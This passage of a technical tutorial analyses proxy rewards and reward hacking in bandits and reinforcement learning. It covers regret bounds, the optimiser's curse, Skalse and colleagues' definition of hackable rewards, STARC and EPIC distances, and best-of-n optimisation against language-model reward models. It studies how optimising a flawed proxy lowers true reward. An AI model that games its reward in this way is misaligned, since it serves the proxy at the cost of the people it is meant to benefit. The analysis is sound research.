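The entries of an occupancy measure add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if the two rewards differ by at most $e$ for every state and action, then for every policy $\pi$

$$\big|J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi)\big| = \Big|\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\big(\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)\big)\Big| \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Applying this to the truly best policy and to the agent's policy, as before, gives

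$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi) \le \mathrm{Reg}_{\hat R}(\pi) + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra term is 2, which is 2% of the maximum return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Whether a loss of 2 is small depends on how much the policies' returns differ. If the best policy earns 60 and a careless one earns 58.5, the bound doesn't rule out the careless one, because its true regret is only 1.5.

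The condition on $e$ is also strict, because it must hold for every state and action, including those that no sensible policy would reach, and it does not account for errors of opposite sign, which can cancel along a policy's path.

### When the extra term remains and when it disappears

Collecting more clicks reduces the agent's uncertainty about the proxy means but doesn't change $e$, the distance between the proxy means and the true means. The extra term therefore stays at $2e$ per round.

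A related problem can occur even when the agent observes the true reward. If there are too many actions to try each one, the agent has to generalise, for instance by assuming that reward is a linear function of the actions' features. If that assumption is only approximately right, the model is misspecified. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reviews results for rewards that lie within $\epsilon$ of a linear function of $d$ features. One algorithm has regret of order $d\sqrt T + \epsilon\sqrt d\,T$, up to logarithmic factors. Bogunovic and Krause show that a term of order $\epsilon T$ is unavoidable for a closely related class of models.

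For a proxy, the linear term is an upper limit, and the actual linear loss is zero if both rewards have the same best action. Suppose the pupils were less fond of finished answers, so that C had a proxy mean of 0.25 and the other proxy means were unchanged. The largest error would be 0.1, and the conversion would bound true regret at about 202,500 over a million questions. But A would now be the best arm under both rewards. Both regrets would then be sums over the same uses of B and C, weighted by different gaps, so true regret is at most proxy regret times the largest ratio of true gap to proxy gap. This ratio is 0.2/0.05 = 4 for B and about 1.4 for C. UCB1's proxy regret is at most about 2,530, so its true regret is at most about 10,100 and grows only logarithmically with $T$. Training UCB1 on the true reward would reduce this bound to about 780. The bound is larger with the proxy because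 the proxy shrinks the gap between A and B to a quarter of its true size, so the agent needs many more questions to tell them apart.

The proxy and true rewards are guaranteed to share a best action if $e$ is less than half the smallest true gap, which in the example means $e < 0.1$. The best action then has a proxy mean of at least $R(a^*) - e$, and no other action can reach that level. The case with C at 0.25 shows that this condition is not necessary. If the proxy ties a truly inferior action for first place, however, an agent can choose that action forever without any proxy regret.

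### A theorem that separates overestimates from underestimates

For the original proxy, where C has a proxy mean of 0.8, the largest error is 0.6. The basic conversion then allows a loss of 1.2 per question, which is uninformative because rewards only range from 0 to 1.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more precise result. They study how to choose a policy from a fixed set of recorded data, where the proxy is the value that the data suggest for each policy. But their Theorem 1 applies to any set of options, such as arms or policies. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its proxy value, and let $x^*$ and $\hat x$ be the options that maximise $f$ and $\hat f$. Then

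$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x\Big(\big[f(x^*) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - \hat f(x)\big]\Big) + \sup_x\big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\big).$$

With finitely many options, "inf" and "sup" are the smallest and largest values. The first term is the smallest sum, across all options, of an option's true shortfall and the amount by which the proxy underestimates that option. The second term is the largest amount by which the proxy overestimates any option.

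To prove it, add and subtract $\hat f(\hat x)$:

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) = \big[f(x^*) - \hat f(\hat x)\big] + \big[\hat f(\hat x) - f(\hat x)\big].$$

The second bracket is the overestimate of the chosen option, so it cannot exceed the largest overestimate. For the first bracket, $\hat f(\hat x) \ge \hat f(x)$ for every $x$, since $\hat x$ has the highest proxy value. Hence

$$f(x^*) - \hat f(\hat x) \le f(x^*) - \hat f(x) = \big[f(x^*) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

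This holds for every $x$, so it holds for the $x$ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which completes the proof.

The smallest value occurs at $x = \hat x$, where the two sides are equal. So the theorem is loose only because it replaces the chosen option's overestimate with the largest overestimate, and it gives the exact loss when these are equal.

That is the case for the homework service. The first term is $0.7 - 0.8 = -0.1$ and the second is 0.6, so the theorem gives 0.5, which is exactly what the service loses per question by settling on C. Buckman and colleagues use an even smaller example to show that the bound can be exact. Two options have true values 0 and 1, and the proxy gives both a value of 1. (Their appendix breaks the tie in favour of the good option, but the two sides are equal only if the tie goes to the bad one.)

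The theorem assumes that the decision-maker has already found the option with the highest proxy value. For an agent that is still learning, the same argument adds its proxy regret:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(T;\hat R) \le \mathrm{Reg}_{\hat R}(T;\hat R) + T\cdot(\text{right-hand side of Theorem 1}).$$

Each of the two terms in Theorem 1 is at most $e$, so this is never worse than the basic conversion.

Theorem 1 also applies to whole policies. On the news site with fresh and weary readers, the error in a single state and action was as large as 0.7, so the discounted conversion allows a loss of 14 even though the maximum return is 10. The first term in Theorem 1 is the best true return minus the highest proxy return, 8 − 6.3 = 1.7. The largest overestimate is that of "always teaser", 6.3 − 0.2 = 6.1. The two terms add up to 7.8, which is the true regret of "always teaser".

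### Why overestimates do more harm

The second term can be large if the proxy greatly overestimates even one option. The first term is small as long as there is at least one good option that the proxy does not greatly underestimate. The table shows what happens to the homework service under different proxies, with the true means fixed at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Proxy means of A, B, C | Largest error $e$ | Basic conversion, $2e$ | Theorem 1 | Loss on the proxy's best arm |
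|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.55, 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.55, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.55, 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the proxy undervalues the best arm by 0.6, but the agent chooses B instead and loses only 0.2. In the third row, the proxy badly undervalues B and C, but this has no effect. But in the last row, the proxy undervalues every good arm, so the agent chooses C even though the proxy overestimates nothing.

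A few overestimates can mislead an agent in a larger environment too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes three proxies that equal the true reward except for a bonus on three transitions. The researchers sampled a policy from the bottom quarter by true return and put the bonus on the three transitions it visited most. They set the bonus high enough that the best policy under the proxy also fell in the bottom quarter. The resulting policies ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return. This shows that three errors can be enough, but because the researchers designed the proxies to cause poor performance, it doesn't show how often such errors arise by accident.

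Buckman and colleagues found the asymmetry when they trained agents on 500,000 recorded steps from each of four simplified Atari games. The play that produced the data ranged from near-optimal to random. A method that used its value estimates without adjustment did well on random data and poorly on near-optimal data, as the theorem suggests. Near-optimal play provides accurate values for good policies, which keeps the first term small. But it provides little information about other policies, and the method picks one whose value it overestimates.

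They also argue that such failures should be common in practice. Most tasks have vastly more bad policies than good ones, and a dataset can cover only a small share of them. An agent that picks a policy because of an error will therefore usually pick a bad one. This is a plausibility argument rather than a theorem. It motivates pessimistic algorithms, which lower the scores of options with little data.

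### The optimiser's curse

Decision-makers can tend to select overestimated options even when the proxy is unbiased. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that if a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, its actual value is on average lower than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. They call this the optimiser's curse.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, three options all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision-maker should expect a disappointment of 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors then decide the choice less often. According to their 2007 correction of a simulation error in the original paper, the expected disappointment is 0.54 when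 the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart, while the chance of picking the best option rises from 73% to 98%. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, reaching about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 equally good options.

Disappointment can occur without regret. With three equally good options, every choice is a best choice, so regret is zero despite the disappointment of 0.85. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and that the decision itself need not be bad. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which discusses evaluating the winning treatment in an experiment, also separates the two. If the best treatment wins, there is no regret, even when its estimate is far too high.

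The identity in the proof of Theorem 1 gives the exact relationship:

$$\underbrace{f(x^*) - f(\hat x)}_{\text{regret}} = \underbrace{\hat f(\hat x) - f(\hat x)}_{\text{disappointment}} - \big[\hat f(\hat x) - f(x^*)\big].$$

The homework service expects 0.8 from C and gets 0.2, a disappointment of 0.6. The proxy value of C exceeds the best true value by 0.1, so regret is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the estimates are right on average, the last bracket cannot be negative in expectation, because the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the averages. Expected regret is then at most expected disappointment. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same inequality, a case of Jensen's, to derive the optimizer's curse and relate it to overfitting in machine learning. The bound can fail when the proxy is biased. In the last row of the table above, the agent expects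 0.2 from C and gets 0.2, so its disappointment is zero, but its regret is 0.5.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what the decision-maker expected beforehand. If all the estimates are equally noisy and start from the same expectation, the adjustment makes the forecast more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some are noisier than others, it moves those further and can change which option is chosen. The adjustment treats the errors as random. More data also reduce random errors, but UCB1 could not detect from any number of clicks that pupils like finished answers for the wrong reason.

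Selection also makes a proxy's average accuracy misleading. Suppose the service's past records contain A and B in equal numbers and C in 2% of lessons. The proxy's average absolute error over those records is about 0.086, which looks acceptable. After training, the agent almost always uses C, so the average error over its own lessons is close to 0.6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about reward models, which are trained to predict which responses people prefer. A reward model that is accurate on average over the observed comparisons can still cause large regret, because optimisation concentrates on responses whose scores are much too high.

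How much harm this can do depends on which policies the optimiser can reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) measures the largest overestimate within a given class of policies. This is the second term of Theorem 1, restricted to that class. The paper treats it as a measure of capacity rather than a prediction, because a particular optimiser may never find the worst case.

### What a better learner changes

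A better learner reaches the proxy's best arm sooner. Whether that helps depends on which arm it is.

For the homework service, each use of A instead of C loses 0.2 in clicks and gains 0.5 in true reward. Only exploration therefore keeps UCB1's true regret below 500,000, and a more efficient learner would explore less. By the Lai–Robbins formula, the best rate for this problem corresponds to about 132 uses of A and 87 of B over a million questions. Proxy regret would be about 48, compared with UCB1's guarantee of about 1,000, while true regret would be about 499,900. If the proxy mean of C were 0.25, more efficient learning would instead lower true regret, because the agent would settle on A sooner.

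Optimising the proxy can also raise true reward at first and lower it later. Suppose the service adds option D, a blank reply with a mean of 0 under both rewards. Picking among the four options at random gives an average true reward of 0.35. If the agent instead picks each option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\hat R(a))$, a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation of the proxy. As $\beta$ rises to about 2.2, true reward increases to about 0.39, mainly because the agent picks the blank reply less often. After that, the shift towards finished answers has the larger effect, and true reward falls, returning to 0.35 when $\beta$ is about 5.5 and then heading towards 0.2. Proxy reward increases throughout.

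*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under its regularity conditions, stronger optimisation either always helps, always hurts, or switches between the two at a single turning point, which the paper calls the hacking threshold.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a common way to optimise a language model's output without further training. It generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the reward model scores the chosen response above a single random response with probability $n/(n+1)$, but the chosen response's true regret can grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. Going from 1 response to 99 raises the win rate from 50% to 99%, and the regret that the reward model's errors can cause increases roughly tenfold.

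A weaker learner may never find the error. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy gradient, the standard method for training language models by reinforcement learning. It gradually raises the probability of outputs that score above average. In a simplified model with exact gradients and a single prompt, they find that an output that scores below the initial average generally does not attract probability. So scoring such an output wrongly is usually harmless, unless it is the best output. This matches the asymmetry in Theorem 1.

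They also identify errors in the proxy that help training. If the initial policy is more likely to produce a mediocre output than the best one, policy gradient can get stuck near the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time, even when it trains on the true reward. In the homework example, a service that starts out giving mostly hints might reach A faster if the proxy undervalued B.

An overestimate can also be harmless if the initial policy almost never produces the overestimated output. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy then stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time. But the maximum initial probability their theorem allows falls exponentially with training time. In their model, with feature vectors of length 1, an error of 0.6 and a tolerance of 0.01 between the two policies, the output's initial probability must be below about 1.5 in a million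 for one unit of training time and below about 7 in 100 billion for two.

A no-regret algorithm cannot benefit from overlooking C in this way, because its proxy regret stays sublinear only if the fraction of rounds in which it doesn't use C goes to zero.

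## How to measure the distance between two reward functions

The conversions so far describe a proxy by its numerical error, which is a poor guide to how differently two reward functions rank policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two examples. The rewards $R$ and $100R$ rank all policies identically, although their values are far apart. A tiny reward $\varepsilon R$ and its negative $-\varepsilon R$ are numerically close, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

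The discounted conversion is misleading in both examples. If $R$ has values up to 1 and the proxy is $100R$, the largest error is 99. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the conversion then gives a bound of 1,980 on the loss, even though the best policy under the proxy has no regret under $R$. If the true reward is $\varepsilon R$ and the proxy is $-\varepsilon R$, for a small $\varepsilon > 0$, the conversion gives a small bound, but an agent that maximises the proxy chooses the worst possible policy. A more useful distance would compare only how the two reward functions rank policies.

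### Changes that preserve the ranking of all policies

Let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depend on the current state, the action and the next state $s'$. Three kinds of change to the reward leave the ranking of all policies unchanged.

Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a positive constant.

Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

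Along any run, the added terms cancel in pairs. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ at the first step and loses the same amount, after discounting, at the second. This continues until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, which depends only on where runs start.

Redistribution over next states changes how the reward depends on the next state $s'$ but keeps its expected value for each state and action. If a report leaves a reader fresh 80% of the time, a reward of 1 when the reader stays fresh and 0 otherwise has the same expected value as a reward of 0.8 in both cases. A transition that can never occur can have any reward, since it doesn't affect the expected value.

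The example of the news site with fresh and weary readers shows how misleading individual rewards can be. The true reward is worth to the reader, and the potential is 0 for a fresh reader and 1 for a weary one. As before, a report leads to a fresh reader, a teaser leads to a weary one, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| State, action | True reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, report | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
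| Fresh, teaser | 0.2 | +0.9 | 1.1 |
| Weary, report | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Weary, teaser | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The shaped reward is higher for a teaser than for a report in both states. But the return is still 1.1 − 9 × 0.1 = 0.2 for "always teaser" and 8 for "always report". Lower rewards once the reader is weary offset the immediate gain from showing a teaser.

For a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work by Skalse and Abate. Shaping preserves the ranking under any transition probabilities, but redistribution preserves it only under those used to take the average.

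### Why almost every proxy is hackable

One could require that a proxy never rank two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if, for some pair of policies, one function gives the first policy a strictly higher return and the other gives the second a strictly higher return, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may give two policies equal returns when the true reward does not, but raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

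One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot makes a definite choice about each room, but becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic gives a reward of 1 under both functions. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 gives an expected reward of only 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward.

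Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return, as a constant reward does.

The reason is geometric. The return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so each reward function has a direction in which its return increases fastest within the polytope of achievable occupancy measures. Let $u$ and $v$ be these directions for the two rewards, each scaled to length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction $u - v$ changes the first return in proportion to

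$$(u - v)\cdot u = 1 - \cos\theta$$

and the second in proportion to

$$(u - v)\cdot v = -(1 - \cos\theta).$$

Unless $\theta = 0$, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. From any point inside the polytope, a small enough step in any direction stays inside, so some policy corresponds to the point it reaches. In the robot example, the step means cleaning the kitchen more and the other two rooms slightly less.

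The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that do well under the proxy, because it covers any set of policies that contains a region of the policy space, however small. Policies within a fixed distance of the optimal return form such a set, and so do policies that take one action with probability at least 0.99 in every state.

There are exceptions for sets without such a region. For any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancy measures, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. We can find one by gradually turning the direction of the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. The reward at which they tie is the proxy. The set of all deterministic policies is finite, which is why the proxy that gives reward for the attic and the bedroom can be unhackable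 as long as the robot doesn't randomise. Some infinite sets, such as one policy together with certain lines of mixtures of two others, also allow unhackable proxies.

An agent optimising a hackable proxy can still do well, because the definition counts any disagreement, however small its effect and however unlikely an optimiser is to encounter it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. It also treats both kinds of disagreement alike, although a policy with high true return and low proxy return is usually less worrying than the reverse. Since nearly every proxy is hackable, a designer needs to know how much the disagreements can reduce true return.

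### Building a STARC metric

STARC metrics (short for "standardised reward comparison") measure the distance between two reward functions after removing the three harmless changes. Skalse and colleagues construct them in three steps.

The first step, canonicalisation, replaces each reward by a standard representative of all rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. One way is to choose any fixed reference policy $\pi$ and compute

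$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return of the reference policy from state $s$ under $R$. This is the gain from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to the reference policy. Taking the average over $s'$ removes redistribution, and subtracting the value of the current state removes shaping.

The second step divides the result by its length, which removes positive scaling. A reward that gives every policy the same return becomes zero in the first step and stays zero. The third step measures the distance between the two results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) halves this distance, which gives a number between 0 and 1 when both steps use the ordinary Euclidean length. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically,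 and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

For the news site, "always report" is a convenient reference policy because it makes the canonicalised value of a report 0 in both states. Under clicks, $V^\pi$ is 5 for a fresh reader and 0.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8 for a weary one. A teaser shown to a fresh reader therefore has a canonicalised value of 0.9 + 0.9 × 4.8 − 5 = 0.22. The table compares three proxies with worth to the reader. The first is 100 times the shaped reward above, the second is clicks, and the third is clicks minus 0.3 for every teaser shown.

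| | Worth to reader | Shaped worth × 100 | Clicks | Clicks with fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicalised, fresh teaser | −0.87 | −87 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| Canonicalised, weary teaser | −0.77 | −77 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Normalised pair | (−0.75, −0.66) | (−0.75, −0.66) | (0.88, 0.48) | (−0.41, −0.91) |
| Distance from worth | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Worst loss, as a share of the true range | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.34 |

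STARC is a family of metrics, so the distances depend on the choices made in each step. For example, the distance between clicks and worth would be 0.97 instead of 0.99 if the reference policy were "always teaser".

The last row gives the most true return an agent can lose by moving to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high. True returns range from 0.2 to 8, and moving from "always report" to "always teaser" raises clicks but lowers the true return by the full 7.8.

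With the fee, the three deterministic behaviours are in the same order under both rewards, with "always report" the best policy. But suppose the site shows only reports to about 75% of readers, chosen at random, and only teasers to the rest. This policy has the same proxy return, about 4.58, as alternating between teasers and reports for every reader, but its true return is 6.07 instead of 3.42. An agent could therefore switch from the random split to alternating without lowering its proxy return, and lose 2.65 in true return, or 34% of the range.

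### The bounds on worst-case regret

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric $d$ limits such losses from both sides. Suppose that the proxy ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, so that $J_{\hat R}(\pi_2) \ge J_{\hat R}(\pi_1)$. Then

$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \le U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R,\hat R).$$

There is also always some pair of policies, ranked in this way by the proxy, for which

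$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \ge L\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R,\hat R).$$

The positive constants $U$ and $L$ depend on the environment and the chosen metric, but not on the two rewards. The factor in brackets expresses the loss as a share of the range of true returns. A loss of 2 is serious if the returns of the best and worst policies differ by 3, and minor if they differ by 1,000.

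The proof of the upper bound applies the argument behind the discounted conversion to the standardised rewards and then undoes the standardisation. The proof of the lower bound projects the two rewards onto the space of occupancy measures. The angle between the projections determines how much the rewards can disagree, and every STARC metric is equivalent to this angle up to constant factors. Any other metric with both bounds must also be equivalent to the STARC metrics up to constant factors. Karwowski and colleagues use the same angle to decide when to stop optimising a proxy.

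If $\pi_1$ is the truly best policy and $\pi_2$ is the proxy's best policy, the upper bound limits the true regret of an agent that optimises the proxy perfectly. The same proof extends to an agent that still has some proxy regret. If $n$ is the length used in the normalisation step, then for $K$ episodes

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(K;\hat R) \le \frac{n(c(R))}{n(c(\hat R))}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\hat R}(K;\hat R) + K\cdot U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R,\hat R).$$

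The fraction converts proxy units into units of the true reward. For clicks with the fee, it is about 5.9, so each unit of proxy regret counts as 5.9 units of worth. The second term again grows linearly with the number of episodes, unless the distance is zero. Using the bound as a guarantee also requires a value for $U$. Dividing the last row of the table above by the distance gives about 1.0 for clicks and 1.6 for clicks with the fee, so $U$ must be at least 1.6 here. The constant from the proof can be far larger in environments with many states and a discount factor near 1.

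### EPIC and DARD

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the first method for comparing reward functions directly. EPIC is designed to work without knowledge of the environment's dynamics. It first removes shaping from each reward function by averaging rewards over fixed distributions of states and actions. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting functions over transitions drawn from a chosen coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

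Because EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, it can reveal differences between rewards that would matter only in another environment. In one of the paper's gridworlds, two rewards with an EPIC distance of 0.27 have the same best policy if the agent always moves as intended, but different best policies if it sometimes slips. Training a policy on each reward in the version without slipping would not have revealed this difference.

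However, EPIC cannot remove redistribution, which depends on the dynamics. On the news site, a report never leads to a weary reader and a teaser never leads to a fresh one. If we set the reward for these impossible transitions to 0 and change nothing else, every policy's return stays the same. The STARC distance between the original and changed reward functions is 0, but the EPIC distance, computed with uniform distributions, is 0.42.

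Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of the proxy's best policy:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\hat\pi) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

Here $K$ measures coverage, not the number of episodes. For each transition, $K$ times its probability under the coverage distribution must be at least its probability under either optimal policy at any time. For a uniform coverage distribution on the news site, $K$ could be as large as 8, which would make the factor in front of $\lVert R\rVert_2 D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$ 1,280. No policy there can lose more than 7.8, so the bound is informative only if the EPIC distance is about one hundredth or less.

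Skalse and colleagues object that $\lVert R\rVert_2$, the overall size of the reward, is the wrong scale. It can be very large even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return, for instance because of shaping. They prove that EPIC has no upper bound of the STARC form, which measures loss relative to the range of returns, and no lower bound either. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound in all environments, because every policy can have the same return if actions don't affect what happens next.

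DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the transition probabilities to remove shaping. According to Skalse and colleagues, it still doesn't remove redistribution, can be affected by impossible transitions, and has no proven regret bound.

| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the dynamics | none | transition probabilities | transition probabilities, or samples of transitions |
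| Ignores shaping and scaling | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores redistribution | no | no | yes |
| Upper bound on regret | relative to the size of the reward | none proven | relative to the range of returns |
| Lower bound on worst-case regret | no | no | yes |
| Correlation with regret | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.856 |

The correlations come from an experiment by Skalse and colleagues with 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured regret for optimal policies only, and used the standard Euclidean version of each metric. Summing absolute differences instead raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered far more for EPIC's canonicalisation, where one combination reduced the correlation to 0.052. It isn't clear how well these results from small random problems carry over to real tasks.

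For a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the same researchers had to estimate a STARC distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, although the correct value is 0. Sampling noise inflated all the estimates. They still ranked the candidate rewards in the expected order, but their absolute values would have been useless in a regret bound.

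### Access to the true reward, and coverage

All of these metrics take the true reward as an input. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly recommends them for datasets that include true rewards. If the true reward is expensive to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in $R_P$ whose distance from it is at most $\epsilon$. The triangle inequality then gives

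$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(\hat R, R) \le D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(\hat R, R_P) + \epsilon.$$

This makes it easy to test many proxies, but someone still has to consult the true reward to establish $\epsilon$. If that is impossible, the paper suggests grouping reward models trained by different methods, since agreement between methods makes an answer more likely to be correct. But models trained on the same clicks could all assign high reward to finished answers, even if pupils don't benefit from them.

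The estimated distance also depends on which transitions the test includes. In a maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from random movement and 0.00005 on data from an expert. The distance on random data was smaller than that of any of the four learned rewards in the same test. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. The distance was large (0.397) only on data from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached the misleading state more often.

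For the learned rewards, EPIC distance predicted the agents' returns well. Computed on the random data, the distances were 0.036 and 0.069 for two of the rewards, and agents trained on them had returns of about −5.5. The other two rewards had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward function and train a policy on it. Across two sets of simulated control tasks, a reward's closeness to a reference reward did not predict the policy's score. The rank correlations were −0.08 and +0.08 overall, although they reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. The distances used only transitions from a competent policy, so they might have missed differences elsewhere. More fundamentally, a STARC distance limits the worst loss over all pairs of policies and doesn't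 predict which policies a particular agent will reach. For example, clicks with the fee are 0.21 away from worth to the reader, but an agent that fully optimises them chooses the best policy under the true reward. A less demanding approach requires only that the two rewards correlate on the behaviour of a base policy, an existing policy near which the proxy is trusted.

### How sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to wrong assumptions

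When nobody can write down the true reward, inverse reinforcement learning can be used to infer it from how people act. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward leads to the observed behaviour. In the simplest model, the demonstrator acts optimally. In a second model, the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and chooses better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ determines how consistently the demonstrator picks the better option. In a third, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

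If either of the two noisy models is exactly right and the learner observes the full policy, the learner recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Assuming optimal behaviour is not enough, because rewards with the same best policy can rank other policies differently.

Skalse and Abate study what happens when the model is slightly wrong. They call a model $\epsilon$-robust to an error if the learner is still guaranteed to find a reward within STARC distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. They find that the standard models are not robust to several very small errors.

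The first is a small error in the observed policy. For any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including both noisy models, there is no guarantee at any $\epsilon$ below 1. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ chooses between two actions worth 0.01 and 0. They choose the first 50.25% of the time, and would choose it 49.75% of the time if the rewards were reversed. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequencies can therefore make the learner infer the opposite ranking.

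The second is an error in the discount factor. However small the error is, there is no guarantee at any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. This is a large distance, equivalent to an angle of 60° between the standardised rewards. (The paper describes it as nearly a right angle, but by its formula a right angle gives 0.71.)

For example, suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.89 and gets a reward of 0.5 for acting now and nothing for waiting. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 could explain the person's choices by a cost of 89.5 for acting now and 100 for acting one step later. At 0.90, the later cost counts as 90, so acting now is better by 0.5 and the inferred reward fits the person's behaviour perfectly. At the person's actual discount factor of 0.89, the later cost counts as 89, so the inferred reward wrongly ranks waiting above acting now by 0.5.

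An error in the assumed transition probabilities, however small, has the same effect. In the noisy models, by contrast, the parameter $\beta$ sets how random the demonstrator is assumed to be, and an error of any size in $\beta$ changes the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking of policies.

These are worst-case results. The learner in the example would have to prefer an explanation with two large, nearly equal costs to a much simpler one. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards, for instance to simple ones, might exclude such cases, as long as the restriction doesn't rule out the true reward. Learning the behavioural model and the reward together from the same data doesn't solve the problem in general. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation can always settle on a wrong one.

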